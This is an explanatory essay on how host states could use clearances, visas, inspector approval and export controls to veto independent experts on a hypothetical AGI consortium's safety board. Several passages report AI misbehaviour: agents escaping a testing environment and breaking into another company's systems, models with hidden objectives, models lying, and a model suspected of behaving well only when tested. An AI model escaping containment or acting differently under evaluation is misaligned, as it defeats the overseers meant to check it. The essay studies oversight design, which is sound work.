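# How states can use security clearances, visas and inspector approval to control who serves on expert boards

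## What an expert board does and what it must be able to see

An AGI consortium is a proposed organisation through which several states would jointly develop or control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Its members would repeatedly have to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further or use, and some proposals give independent technical experts a share in that decision. The experts could do this only if governments let them enter the country and the building and read the secret files. A government that controls any one of these forms of access may therefore be able to determine who serves on the board, regardless of the appointment rules.

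No AGI consortium of this kind exists. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single institution that alone in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI. The nearest real project is probably the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab that seven European states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026 with more than €1 billion to start. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. But its founders commit it to open science in the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), whereas an AGI consortium would have models to guard. Any claims about access to such a consortium therefore rest on evidence from other institutions, such as nuclear inspectorates, the international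 civil service and national safety boards, and on some guesswork about how far the comparison holds.

### Delegates and experts

A **state delegate** is a board member who represents a government and follows its instructions. An **expert member** sits on the board because of her technical knowledge and should act independently of every government, including her own.

Published plans differ widely in how much power they give experts relative to government representatives. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), representatives of the investing countries govern the project, and an expert committee's only role is to rule, if necessary, on whether AGI has arrived. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is close to the opposite, giving binding authority to a board of technical experts.

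The difference between delegates and experts matters when a state refuses someone access. If one state will not admit another's delegate, the second state complains and sends someone else, who carries the same instructions and casts the same vote. An expert can't be replaced this way, because she is valuable for what she personally knows and because she might tell the board something that governments would rather not hear. If a state keeps her out and the consortium fills the seat with someone that state finds more acceptable, the board still has the right number of experts but may have lost her knowledge or candor. The replacement could be just as good, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

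An expert member takes no orders from her government, but she still travels on its passport, and many access rules depend on nationality.

### What a safety judgement needs

The board would work from a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Reading it carefully is not enough to judge it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. The paper is about independent auditors of AI companies, but an expert board member would face much the same problem, so its list of what auditors need is a fair first guess at what she would need.

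An expert board first needs to see test results, along with the methods and logs behind them, and to be able to run new tests. Some tests require a version of the model without safety guardrails, which the public never gets, to show how much harm the model could do if the guardrails failed.

Another kind of access is to the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that, combined with its design, make up the whole working model. With the weights, an expert can examine the model's internal workings as it produces an answer, or retrain it and see what changes. Without them, she can mostly only ask it questions and read the replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers gave auditing teams a model with a hidden objective. A team that had the weights and the training data found the objective,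 while a team that could only query the model did not.

It would be easy to conclude that more access is always better, and Goyal and colleagues set out to test this. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The answer depended on the task:

- Where the auditor had to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive.
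- Where it had to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people, more queries and more computing power did more good than more access.
- Where it had to detect lies by four large language models, the first layer of internal access was the crucial one. Against kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training, more access did not always help.

The auditors were simulated, and two of the three tasks used small classifiers, so the results do not show what a board would need before approving a frontier system. But a government could credibly cite them to claim that an expert can manage without the weights, and sometimes that claim will be true.

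A board also needs training records, because it can examine one model thoroughly and still not know whether there is a second one that nobody has mentioned. Compute accounting, which tracks what a developer's computing power was used for and when, is a way to find out, although Brundage and colleagues concede that it is technically hard to do well. Staff interviews help confirm the records and cover what nobody wrote down. Some of the work has to happen on site, either because the owner will not let the material leave or because someone needs to see whether the machines match the paperwork.

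How much a reviewer needs to see depends on how far she can trust the people under review. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors take a company's statements largely at face value and would miss deliberate concealment. At the highest, their conclusions should hold even if a well-funded and determined party is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms control treaties and suggest it may require security clearances and auditors from several jurisdictions. They also judge it infeasible today.

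A consortium of states that do not fully trust one another would presumably want something close to that top level. As trust between members falls, their experts have to see more, but each member also has more reason to be choosy about who the experts are.

Experts who are admitted can also be prevented from seeing what they need. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. In that case a company was restricting access to protect its own information. A government could impose the same limits and enforce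 them with secrecy law.

### Why states would keep some of it secret

The most obvious reason to restrict access is theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model and can strip out its safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that auditors normally expect unrestricted access to records, systems, property and staff, but warns that wider access to weights or training systems creates risks of catastrophic misuse and threats to national security. That warning concerns a company's own internal auditors, and a security service is unlikely to consider a foreign expert on an international board any safer.

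Test results can also be sensitive, because a detailed account of which computer systems a model can break into is useful to anyone who wants to break into them. In June 2026 the US president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An expert member might therefore be barred from seeing the most relevant test result for a model, even though the model's developer has seen it. The surrounding rules can also be hard to obtain. The same order called for a voluntary framework for developers, and the administration reportedly finalised one in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump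 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

A third reason is nationality. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export powers to order the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, call it the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend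 access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not immediately sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The order's legality is open to doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who types a question and reads a reply never sees the underlying technology, so it is a stretch to say that anyone has "released" it to her. That argument would be little help to an expert member, because she may need access to the weights themselves, which the same essay accepts is probably a release.

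### One expert, from nomination to first visit

Ana is an invented expert who studies how AI models deceive the people testing them. She is a national of state A, which makes A her **home state**. She is about to join a consortium whose data centre is in state B. That makes B the **host state**, meaning a state where the consortium has offices or data centres or holds meetings. No rulebook exists for her case, so the path below combines steps that governments and international bodies already use. A real consortium might drop some of them or change their order.

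Someone must first nominate Ana. If only governments can nominate experts, A can block her by proposing someone else, and nobody need ever learn that she was a candidate. If the consortium recruits its experts directly, A may still insist on vetting its own nationals before they work for an international body. If A raises no objection and the members appoint her, Ana becomes an expert member, but she still has not seen anything.

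Ana next needs a **security clearance**, which is a government's decision that it can trust a person with secret information up to a stated level. A clearance that covers the board's ordinary papers may not cover the weights. State A would naturally investigate her, because it holds most of the records on her life. But some of the secrets will be State B's, so B must either accept A's decision or make its own, and Ana could satisfy one government and fail with the other.

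If board members are to inspect sites, B may want a say over each of them. **Designation** is the formal approval of a named person as an inspector for a particular state. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, uses such a system. B's approval would apply only in B, so if the consortium opened a second data centre in state C, Ana would have to seek approval again there. B could also withdraw its consent after she had begun work, which is called **de-designation**. Designation is a looser test than a clearance and leaves more room for politics, because it depends on whether B is willing to have Ana rather than on whether she can keep a secret.

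She also needs a **visa**, a state's permission for a foreigner to enter its territory for a stated purpose and period. Immigration officials will probably handle it under laws written without AI safety boards in mind, and they may not know about her clearance or may have no duty to act on it. They can refuse her, or take so long that the board votes before she arrives, which has the same effect for that vote. If B keeps her out, she may be able to join the meeting by video, but she can't enter the room where the weights are.

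Suppose B lets her in and she reaches the data centre. If B has export rules like the American ones, showing her the weights may count as exporting them to A, in which case someone will need to get an export licence beforehand, in addition to her clearance.

A cleared person must also have a **need-to-know**, meaning that their work requires the particular secret. Ana asks for the model's weights because she suspects that it behaves well only when it detects a test. The official in charge offers her the written test results and an afternoon to question the model, and tells her that a board member needs no more. He may believe this, and he could cite published research on the limited value of extra access. Ana now has her seat, clearance, designation and visa, and the consortium's website lists her as a board member, but she still cannot tell her colleagues whether the model is deceiving them.

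## When control over access becomes a veto over membership

State B never voted on whether Ana, the invented expert, should sit on the board. It could still have settled the question at its border, in its clearance office or at the door of the data centre. This power is an **access veto**: a state can stop a person from serving by refusing her the access that the post requires. A state holds an access veto if four things are true:

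1. Nobody can do the job without a certain kind of access.
2. One state controls that access.
3. That state can refuse it without giving reasons that anyone else may review.
4. A member who does not get the access has to leave the board, or stays and cannot do her job.

The veto exists only if all four claims are true, so a consortium can prevent it by making any one of them false. Other institutions have done this for each of the four, though in most cases only partly.

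### How each premise can fail

Experts can do some work without entering the host country. In August 2025, shortly before the UN General Assembly met in New York, the United States announced that it was denying and revoking the visas of Palestinian representatives. On 19 September the Assembly voted 145 to 5, with six abstentions, to let them take part remotely (United Nations, 2025), which allowed President Abbas to give his address by video. A consortium could let its experts attend meetings in the same way. It would do well to write this into its rules beforehand, since the Assembly's arrangement covered only one session (UN News, 2025). Video is enough for giving a speech, but Ana would also need a remote connection to the weights.

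One state may not control access if there is another way to get it. The closest case is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a seven-seat court for appeals in trade disputes. The United States has emptied it by withholding consent to new judges. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). This dispute is about appointments rather than access, but in both situations one government can withhold something that every member needs.

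Some WTO members have got around the block by agreeing to take their appeals to arbitrators, but this helps only in disputes between members who have joined the arrangement. In the EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the European Union still complained that the WTO had not guaranteed a binding two-stage process since December 2019. For a consortium, the equivalent would be a second copy of the weights in another member state, where Ana could work if B turned her away. But a second copy would give thieves a second target, and B would have to let it leave the country before any dispute began.

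The WTO's experience suggests that a duty to give reasons would not solve the problem of unreviewable refusals. In May 2016 the United States announced that it would block a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body. It objected to his part in several decisions it disagreed with, according to Good Authority's *The U.S. is causing a major controversy in the World Trade Organization*. The reasons were public, and thirteen former WTO Appellate Body members (2016) wrote a letter arguing that they were bad ones. Chang still lost his seat, because the United States did not have to persuade anyone.

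A consortium needs someone who can reject the host's reasons and let the person in. American trial judges have this power in part of jury selection. Each side can strike a limited number of jurors without explanation, but beyond that number, a lawyer must convince the judge that a juror is unfit to serve. A reviewer for the consortium would often have to read secret evidence about the candidate and so would need a clearance too, which the host might also refuse.

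Finally, a member who lacks some of the access may still do useful work. The US Congress set up the ten-member 9/11 Commission to investigate the attacks of September 2001. In November 2003 the White House agreed to give four of the ten varying access to the president's daily intelligence briefs. It limited what they could tell the other six and wanted to review their notes, according to Democracy Now! (2003). The other six kept their seats. The commission's chair and vice-chair defended the deal in *9/11 Panel* (Kean and Hamilton, 2003), pointing out that no president had ever before shown these papers to anyone but the most senior officials. Max Cleland, another commissioner, called the investigation "now compromised".

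They could both be right, because the commission learned things it would otherwise have missed, but most commissioners had to rely on what colleagues were free to tell them. Letting some members look on behalf of the rest works best when several members have the necessary skill. If Ana is the board's only specialist in deceptive models, a colleague with better access may not know what to look for.

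### Blocking, removing and delaying

A state can veto an expert before or after she joins a board. In the Houston Journal of International Law, Kelsey Cox traces how, from 2011 to 2018, the United States blocked both new candidates for the Appellate Body and members seeking second terms. Blocking a newcomer is easier because she has no record on the board for anyone to defend. Removing a sitting member attracts more attention, but it lets the state choose its target based on her past decisions. Iran, for example, had already seen how several experienced inspectors worked when it withdrew its consent to them in 2023.

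The former WTO Appellate Body members warned that this link between a judge's rulings and his future could open the way to "inappropriate pressures", and they proposed replacing the renewable four-year term with a single longer one. If a consortium did the same, Ana would no longer need B's support for a second term, but B could still cancel her visa or clearance partway through her only term, so her access would also have to last as long as the term does.

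States can also exclude a whole nationality. In June 1981, days after Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, Roger Richter, an American inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), resigned and testified to the US Senate. In a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), he said that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out inspections in Iraq since 1976, although Iraq had recently approved a Frenchman.

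If a state vetoes one person, the consortium can look for someone similar, but a veto over a nationality may exclude everyone with a particular skill if most of them come from one or two countries. The American order of June 2026 was indiscriminate in this way, cutting off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. Some ordinary secrecy markings also exclude people by nationality. The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress created to study that war, expected to draft much of its work as Secret/No Foreign Nationals. Ana could pass every background check and still not be allowed to read those drafts.

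The same commission shows how much harm delay can do without any refusal. Military Times' *Afghanistan War Commission seeks better resources for daunting task* (2024) reports that two years before the commission's August 2026 deadline, some of its staff and commissioners were still waiting for clearances. It also had no computers for its secret work, although it had asked the Defense Department for classified computer support in February. The commission's spokesman said he believed the department was acting in good faith.

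The 9/11 Commission also had trouble with clearances. OODA Loop (2003) reported that only three of its members had them in early March 2003. By July the 9/11 Commission (2003) acknowledged that the government had expedited the clearances, but warned that "every day lost complicates our work". Thomas Kean later asked for at least 60 more days. In PBS's *9/11 Probe* he attributed this to several delays, including one unrelated to access, which arose because he and Hamilton had both replaced people appointed earlier.

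A refusal gives the expert a decision to appeal against, but with a delay it may be impossible to tell whether anyone has made one. An initial Top Secret clearance for employees of US defence contractors now takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. An expert who waited that long would lose a third of a two-year term to normal processing.

Comparing an expert's wait for clearance with the usual one may not expose a deliberate delay, because official data on clearance times can be unreliable. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) analysed such data, it found 86% of them inaccurate, mostly because of a calculation method that officials say they have since changed.

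Provisional access would help. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of people going through US government vetting can start work after a preliminary decision. A government seems very unlikely to give a foreigner access to model weights on that basis, but a preliminary decision might be enough for ordinary board papers.

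### What one missing expert can change

Suppose five experts sit on the board and any three of them can block a training run. Three want to block a run, but the host state withdraws the clearance of one of them, and her seat stays empty. Only two votes to block remain, so the run goes ahead even though nobody has changed their mind or broken a voting rule.

The outcome depends on details that treaty drafters might think minor. If a substitute takes the seat and also votes to block, the host gains nothing. If four experts had wanted to block the run, losing one would not have stopped them. Requiring only a majority of the experts present would not let the remaining two block it, since two out of four is not a majority.

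Reversing the default, so that a run needs three votes to go ahead, helps because excluding a critic does not give the two experts in favour the third vote they need. But a state that wants to stop a run can now do so by excluding a supporter when exactly three experts are in favour. The consortium has to decide whether it is more worried about a dangerous run going ahead or about a member state stopping a safe one. For a safety board, the dangerous run is presumably the greater worry.

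A host can also act earlier, by striking experts while the consortium is deciding who is eligible. Suppose a roster has 15 experts, ranked from 1 (the most lenient) to 15 (the strictest), so the median is 8. Each time the host strikes the strictest remaining expert, the median falls by half a rank. Striking five lowers it to 5.5. If a treaty rule caps the host at two strikes, the median falls only to 7.

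The median is not very sensitive to the loss of the strictest experts, so it may understate the effect of strikes. If the consortium draws five names by lot for each case from the full roster, the chance that the panel includes at least one of the five strictest is about 92%. If the state strikes two of those five, the chance falls to about 80%, and if it strikes all five, the chance is zero. Strictness isn't the same as good judgement, and an expert who would block everything is not much use. But if a board most needs one person who insists on looking where the others would rather not, the cap preserves most of the chance of having her.

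Caps on strikes work less well when several states want the same thing. Three like-minded states with two strikes each can remove the six strictest experts, which lowers the median to 5, further than a single state could with five strikes. States that want opposite things can do damage that the median doesn't show. If one strikes the five strictest experts and another strikes the five most lenient, the median is still 8, but only the middle of the roster is left.

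It also matters whether states see all the names at once. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (2021) models how lawyers strike jurors in American trials. If the lawyers see the whole panel first, the side that dislikes a lone extreme juror always strikes her. If they see jurors one at a time, she sometimes gets through, because that side may already have used most of its strikes on milder people. A consortium with a cap on vetoes could give its outliers slightly better odds by proposing candidates one by one instead of publishing the full roster.

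### Experts who soften their judgements

The experts in these examples have fixed opinions, but real experts might adjust. If they know the host can exclude them and they want to stay, they may learn to write reports the host will accept, and the host will then rarely need to refuse anyone. This is only a hypothesis, and testing it is much harder than counting refusals, because a softened report looks just like a sincerely mild one.

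The best evidence that dependence changes what reviewers report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. When the researchers changed the arrangement for some plants, the auditors reported more truthfully, and those plants then cut their pollution. But money is a more direct inducement than access, and a prominent scientist has more of a reputation to lose than a commercial auditor, so the effect on an expert board could be much smaller.

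Richter's account of nuclear inspections is closer to the hypothesis. He told the senators that an inspector with adverse findings would have to consider how they might affect his own country's relations. If Iraq asked to postpone a visit, he said, the inspector would naturally agree, to avoid friction. But Richter was only one witness, and he had just resigned because he thought the system had failed. Some of the pressure he described also came from the inspector's home state, and a rule binding only the host would not affect that pressure.

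Organisations, like individuals, can hold back because they expect states to object. *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) describes a widespread assumption at the IAEA before 1991 that states' objections would prevent it from using all of its powers, notably special inspections. But Findlay also attributes the agency's narrow view of its job to tight budgets, engineers' preference for material they could measure, and the lack of a major violation to shake anyone's confidence. Nobody can say how much the fear of refusal contributed. Findlay thinks only a thorough staff survey would reveal what inspectors assume today.

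Even a clear trend towards milder reports would not show that individual experts had become milder, because the host might have replaced the strict ones. Hermansen and Naurin (2026), in *Shaping the Bench*, found a similar pattern at the Court of Justice of the European Union. Ideology influences which judges get another term, and secret voting does not prevent this. Yet Hermansen and Naurin question the common belief that renewable terms make judges less independent. Their results are evidence that governments select judges by ideology, but not that judges change their decisions to keep their seats.

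Molbæk-Steensig (2023) explains that bending to pressure is so hard to prove because courts differ from one another in many ways, and often no particular verdict would show that a judge is independent. She therefore studied a single court, the European Court of Human Rights, over a period when its rules on judges' terms changed.

A consortium could similarly compare an expert's judgements before and after a host gains or loses the power to exclude her. A change would be the most telling evidence that experts soften their judgements to keep their access, provided that the models under review are about as risky as before. The consortium could also ask experts who need the host's consent and experts who don't to assess the same model separately. If early drafts are regularly harsher than the signed reports, and the gap is widest among people whose access is about to expire, softening becomes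 the most likely explanation. With five experts and a few decisions a year, however, it could take a decade to collect enough cases, so the consortium would probably have to guard against softening before it could show that any had occurred.

### The case for letting states refuse

A security official could fairly reply that refusal is often sensible. Some candidates may be spies, and others may have relatives whom a foreign government can threaten. States have a legitimate interest in keeping such people away from model weights. An official who learned of the danger from an informant may be unable to explain the refusal without exposing that source.

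International inspection rules already take these worries into account. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement, quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), requires the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Vetting is also useful. According to the Performance Accountability Council, automated checks on people the US government has already vetted continue to turn up information that security staff did not have and can act on.

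The strongest argument for letting states refuse individuals may be that some states might not join otherwise. In an appendix to the hearings, the US government responded to Richter's testimony by saying that the right to accept or reject individual inspectors had been important in getting states to accept safeguards at all. It added that the agreements contained provisions against excessive use of the right, and that inspectors came from enough different countries to make collusion with an inspected state extremely unlikely. An AGI consortium would face the same trade-off. If a state with large data centres would stay out unless it could refuse people, a board that no state can influence might have very little to oversee.

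None of this makes the four premises false, because a state with honest motives can still have an access veto, and the board loses an expert whatever the motive. But given the official's reply, a refusal can't be treated as proof of political interference. Suppose the host refuses people from the roster of 15 for reasons unrelated to their strictness. The chance that a single refusal hits one of the five strictest is one in three, so one such refusal is not evidence of interference. The chance that two refusals both do is about one in ten. If the host refuses five people, the chance that they are exactly the five strictest is one in 3,003, and an innocent explanation would need other support, such as evidence that the strictest experts mostly come from a country the host has reason to distrust. A cap of two strikes would limit the damage to the board, but it would also leave too few refusals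 to reveal a pattern, unless the consortium kept records over many years.

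## Security clearances and the limits of appeal

A refused clearance is formally easier to contest than most refusals of access. The United States normally gives its own citizens written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal. But the people who decide the appeal work for the government that refused the clearance, and American judges have disagreed since 1988 about when a court may intervene.

### How the United States grants and withdraws clearances

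Nobody can apply for an American security clearance on her own. A government agency, or a company that already does secret work for one, has to sponsor her for a job that requires clearance. If the consortium's data centre were in the United States, Ana would need somebody in the American government to want her cleared. If nobody did, she could not apply, and so she would have no refusal to appeal.

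Her nationality is a bigger problem. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out most of the clearance process and makes only US citizens eligible for a full clearance. An agency can give a foreign employee with special expertise limited access for a particular project if it has compelling reasons and can investigate the last ten years of her life. Even then, she may see nothing more secret than what the United States would release to her country. So if the United States won't share its most sensitive AI files with state A, it can't show them to Ana under this rule, however much it trusts her.

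A sponsored candidate fills in a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check her answers against official records. For higher clearance levels, they also interview her and people who know her.

Other officials then make the decision, using 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money troubles and careless handling of protected information. They must settle any doubt in favour of national security. A normal career for a leading AI researcher, with co-authors, former students and grants in several countries, may well raise doubts.

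If officials approve an applicant, she signs a non-disclosure agreement and can see the classified information she needs for her work. The government keeps checking on her, and an arrest or an unexplained debt can reopen the case. Her agency can suspend her access while it investigates, so she may be unable to work for months before anyone decides her case.

Under Executive Order 12968, officials who intend to refuse or revoke a person's clearance must explain why as fully as national security permits. The person can request the documents behind the explanation, hire a lawyer, reply in writing and appear in person. They can also appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Employees of defence contractors can usually get a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can question witnesses.

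These protections have large gaps. The head of the agency can deny a person one of the steps by certifying that it would damage national security, and she can't challenge the certification. The order also creates no rights she can enforce in court. If her sponsor stops needing her, her access ends with the job, and she has nothing to appeal.

Officials can also skip the process. On 7 August 2026 a Pentagon spokesman announced on social media that Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, had lost his access to classified information and could no longer hold any "sensitive" position. The spokesman accused Kendall of disclosing classified details of Air Force One's capabilities. Kendall denies it and suspects the real reason was his criticism of the administration.

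A contractor facing revocation usually receives a Statement of Reasons, a formal notice to which he can respond with evidence, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). Kendall's lawyer, Mark Zaid, told the paper that the Pentagon had made no contact beyond the social media post and had not identified the information. The Pentagon declined to give its own account and referred the paper to the post.

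Kendall's case is one of many. In August 2025 the administration revoked the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026). Some had worked on the intelligence assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election on Trump's behalf.

Britain has a similar system with an extra layer of review. An employer sponsors the candidate, and a government unit called UK Security Vetting carries out the checks. Foreign nationals can qualify, but the government normally expects about five years' residence for regular access to Secret material and ten for Top Secret. Someone who loses a clearance can appeal within their own organisation and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body that advises the head of the organisation, who can reject its advice.

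The British panel that hears security clearance appeals doesn't take cases from job applicants. If a consortium copied this rule, only sitting experts who lost their clearance could appeal to an outside panel, not new nominees who were refused one.

### What Egan decided and what it left open

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a man who lost his job at a naval facility because the Navy denied him the necessary clearance over his criminal record. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, could also rule that the Navy had been wrong to deny the clearance.

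In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the substance of a decision to deny a security clearance. A clearance is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, perhaps under pressure, and the Court thought that an outside body without security expertise could not reasonably judge such a prediction. It added that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance".

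But the Court assumed that the Board could answer some questions, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) points out. The Board could check whether the agency had denied a clearance, whether the job required one, and whether the agency had followed the proper procedures. A reviewer for a consortium could check the same things without second-guessing anyone's judgement of the expert. Checking whether the job requires the clearance might be especially useful, because a host state could demand a Top Secret clearance for a seat whose work needs much less.

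*Egan* was about the powers of a tribunal that Congress had set up. It did not settle whether a judge can hear a claim that the government revoked a clearance unconstitutionally, for instance to punish someone for a speech. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court allowed a former CIA employee to bring constitutional claims over his dismissal, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. Lower courts have been trying to reconcile the two decisions since.

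The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, tries to separate the decision on a clearance from the method used to reach it. In *Greenberg* (1993), it let federal employees argue that questions in the clearance process violated their privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves. In *Rattigan* (2012), it said that an employee could bring a discrimination claim if a colleague had triggered a review of his clearance by knowingly supplying false information.

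In *Lee* (2024), the D.C. Circuit refused to hear constitutional challenges to a clearance revocation itself. It held that judges have no workable standard for reviewing such decisions, "at least absent congressional action". *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium, includes the argument that *Lee* turned the government's discretion into "near-total immunity" and left more than two million clearance holders open to political discrimination.

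The words about Congress may matter more to a consortium than the rest of *Lee*. If judges lack a standard, Congress could perhaps write one, most obviously in the American law that puts a consortium treaty into effect. Nobody has tested whether the courts would apply it.

Scientists who lose their clearance can get a court to hear their case and still lose, as Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni did. El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born American physicist, had worked for about 18 years at a laboratory that designs reactors for the Navy. In 2008, after he publicly criticised the FBI and American foreign policy, the Energy Department revoked his clearance. A senior official certified that giving him the usual hearing would harm national security.

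In 2010 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, accepted that it could hear constitutional claims about the revocation process, but it ruled against El-Ganayni. He could prove that the department was punishing him for his speeches only if the court examined the department's reasons, and the court thought *Egan* prevented that. An expert who suspects retaliation would face the same difficulty, because she would have to prove the government's motive, which judges are least willing to examine.

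### Zaid's case against the president

Mark Zaid, Kendall's lawyer, is also the plaintiff in the main current lawsuit testing these rules. He has represented whistleblowers, soldiers and intelligence officers for about three decades, and he needs access to classified material to advise them. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump showed Zaid's photo at a rally and called him a "sleazeball".

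In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news outlet reported that the president planned to target Zaid's clearance. In a memorandum on 22 March, the president listed Zaid among people whose access to secrets was "no longer in the national interest" and directed every agency to withdraw it. The agencies then barred him even from documents he had filed for his own clients.

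Zaid sued in May, and on 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to stop enforcing the memorandum against Zaid while the case continued. The judge did not decide that Zaid deserved a clearance. The government had acknowledged that the agencies gave Zaid none of the usual process, so in Judge Ali's view the case concerned a decision to deny him the assessment that other people get, and there was no individual security judgement for a court to second-guess.

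According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the judge thought Zaid was likely to win on several grounds. The government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against him for the clients he represented. It had also probably denied him due process by shutting him out of his chosen profession and publicly accusing him of disloyalty without a hearing. Finally, it had interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

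Zaid got his access back in January 2026, roughly ten months after the memorandum. An expert who lost access for the same length of time would miss about 40% of a two-year term.

Zaid's victory might not last. The government told the court that it would obey the injunction while it appealed, but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*. This exposes a weakness in the distinction between challenging a clearance decision and challenging the method used to reach it. The court could hear Zaid's case because the agencies had skipped the review process entirely. If they had held a full review and reached the same result for the same bad motive, *Lee* might well have barred the case.

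The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 14 May 2026, together with appeals over executive orders against four law firms. The government's lawyer told the judges that courts can't review the president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reports that he also argued the president is not bound by the substance of an existing executive order. If he is right, people can rely on the written reasons and appeals in Executive Order 12968 only while a president chooses to offer them.

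Paul Clement, who represented the law firms, called the president's approach a "blunderbuss" that had replaced a careful 13-step analysis. Abbe Lowell, Zaid's lawyer, said his client was given no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal.

Judge Neomi Rao seemed unconvinced. According to Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'*, she said that the substance of a revocation is not a matter for the courts. She asked what would happen if a president first revoked the executive orders and their procedures, and then made an individual decision. Lowell replied that judges could still examine how the president had reached that decision.

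The D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, whose copy of the docket dates from 22 July 2026, lists the case as ongoing, and there seem to be no reports of a decision since.

A divided panel of the Fourth Circuit ruled that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must let intelligence officers fired over diversity-related assignments appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The ruling does not give the officers their jobs back. Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports that the government has asked the full court to reconsider.

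Even a clear win for Zaid might not help Ana much. The Supreme Court held in 2020, in a case about foreign aid groups, that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution, so she might have no free-speech claim unless she already lived in the United States. The due process ruling depended on public accusations and a ruined career. The host could decline to clear Ana without accusing her publicly, and she could return to her university. She also has no clients whose right to counsel a judge could protect.

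### The removal of Robert Oppenheimer

In a much older case, the US government took away the clearance of a leading scientific adviser, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. He had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and from 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme.

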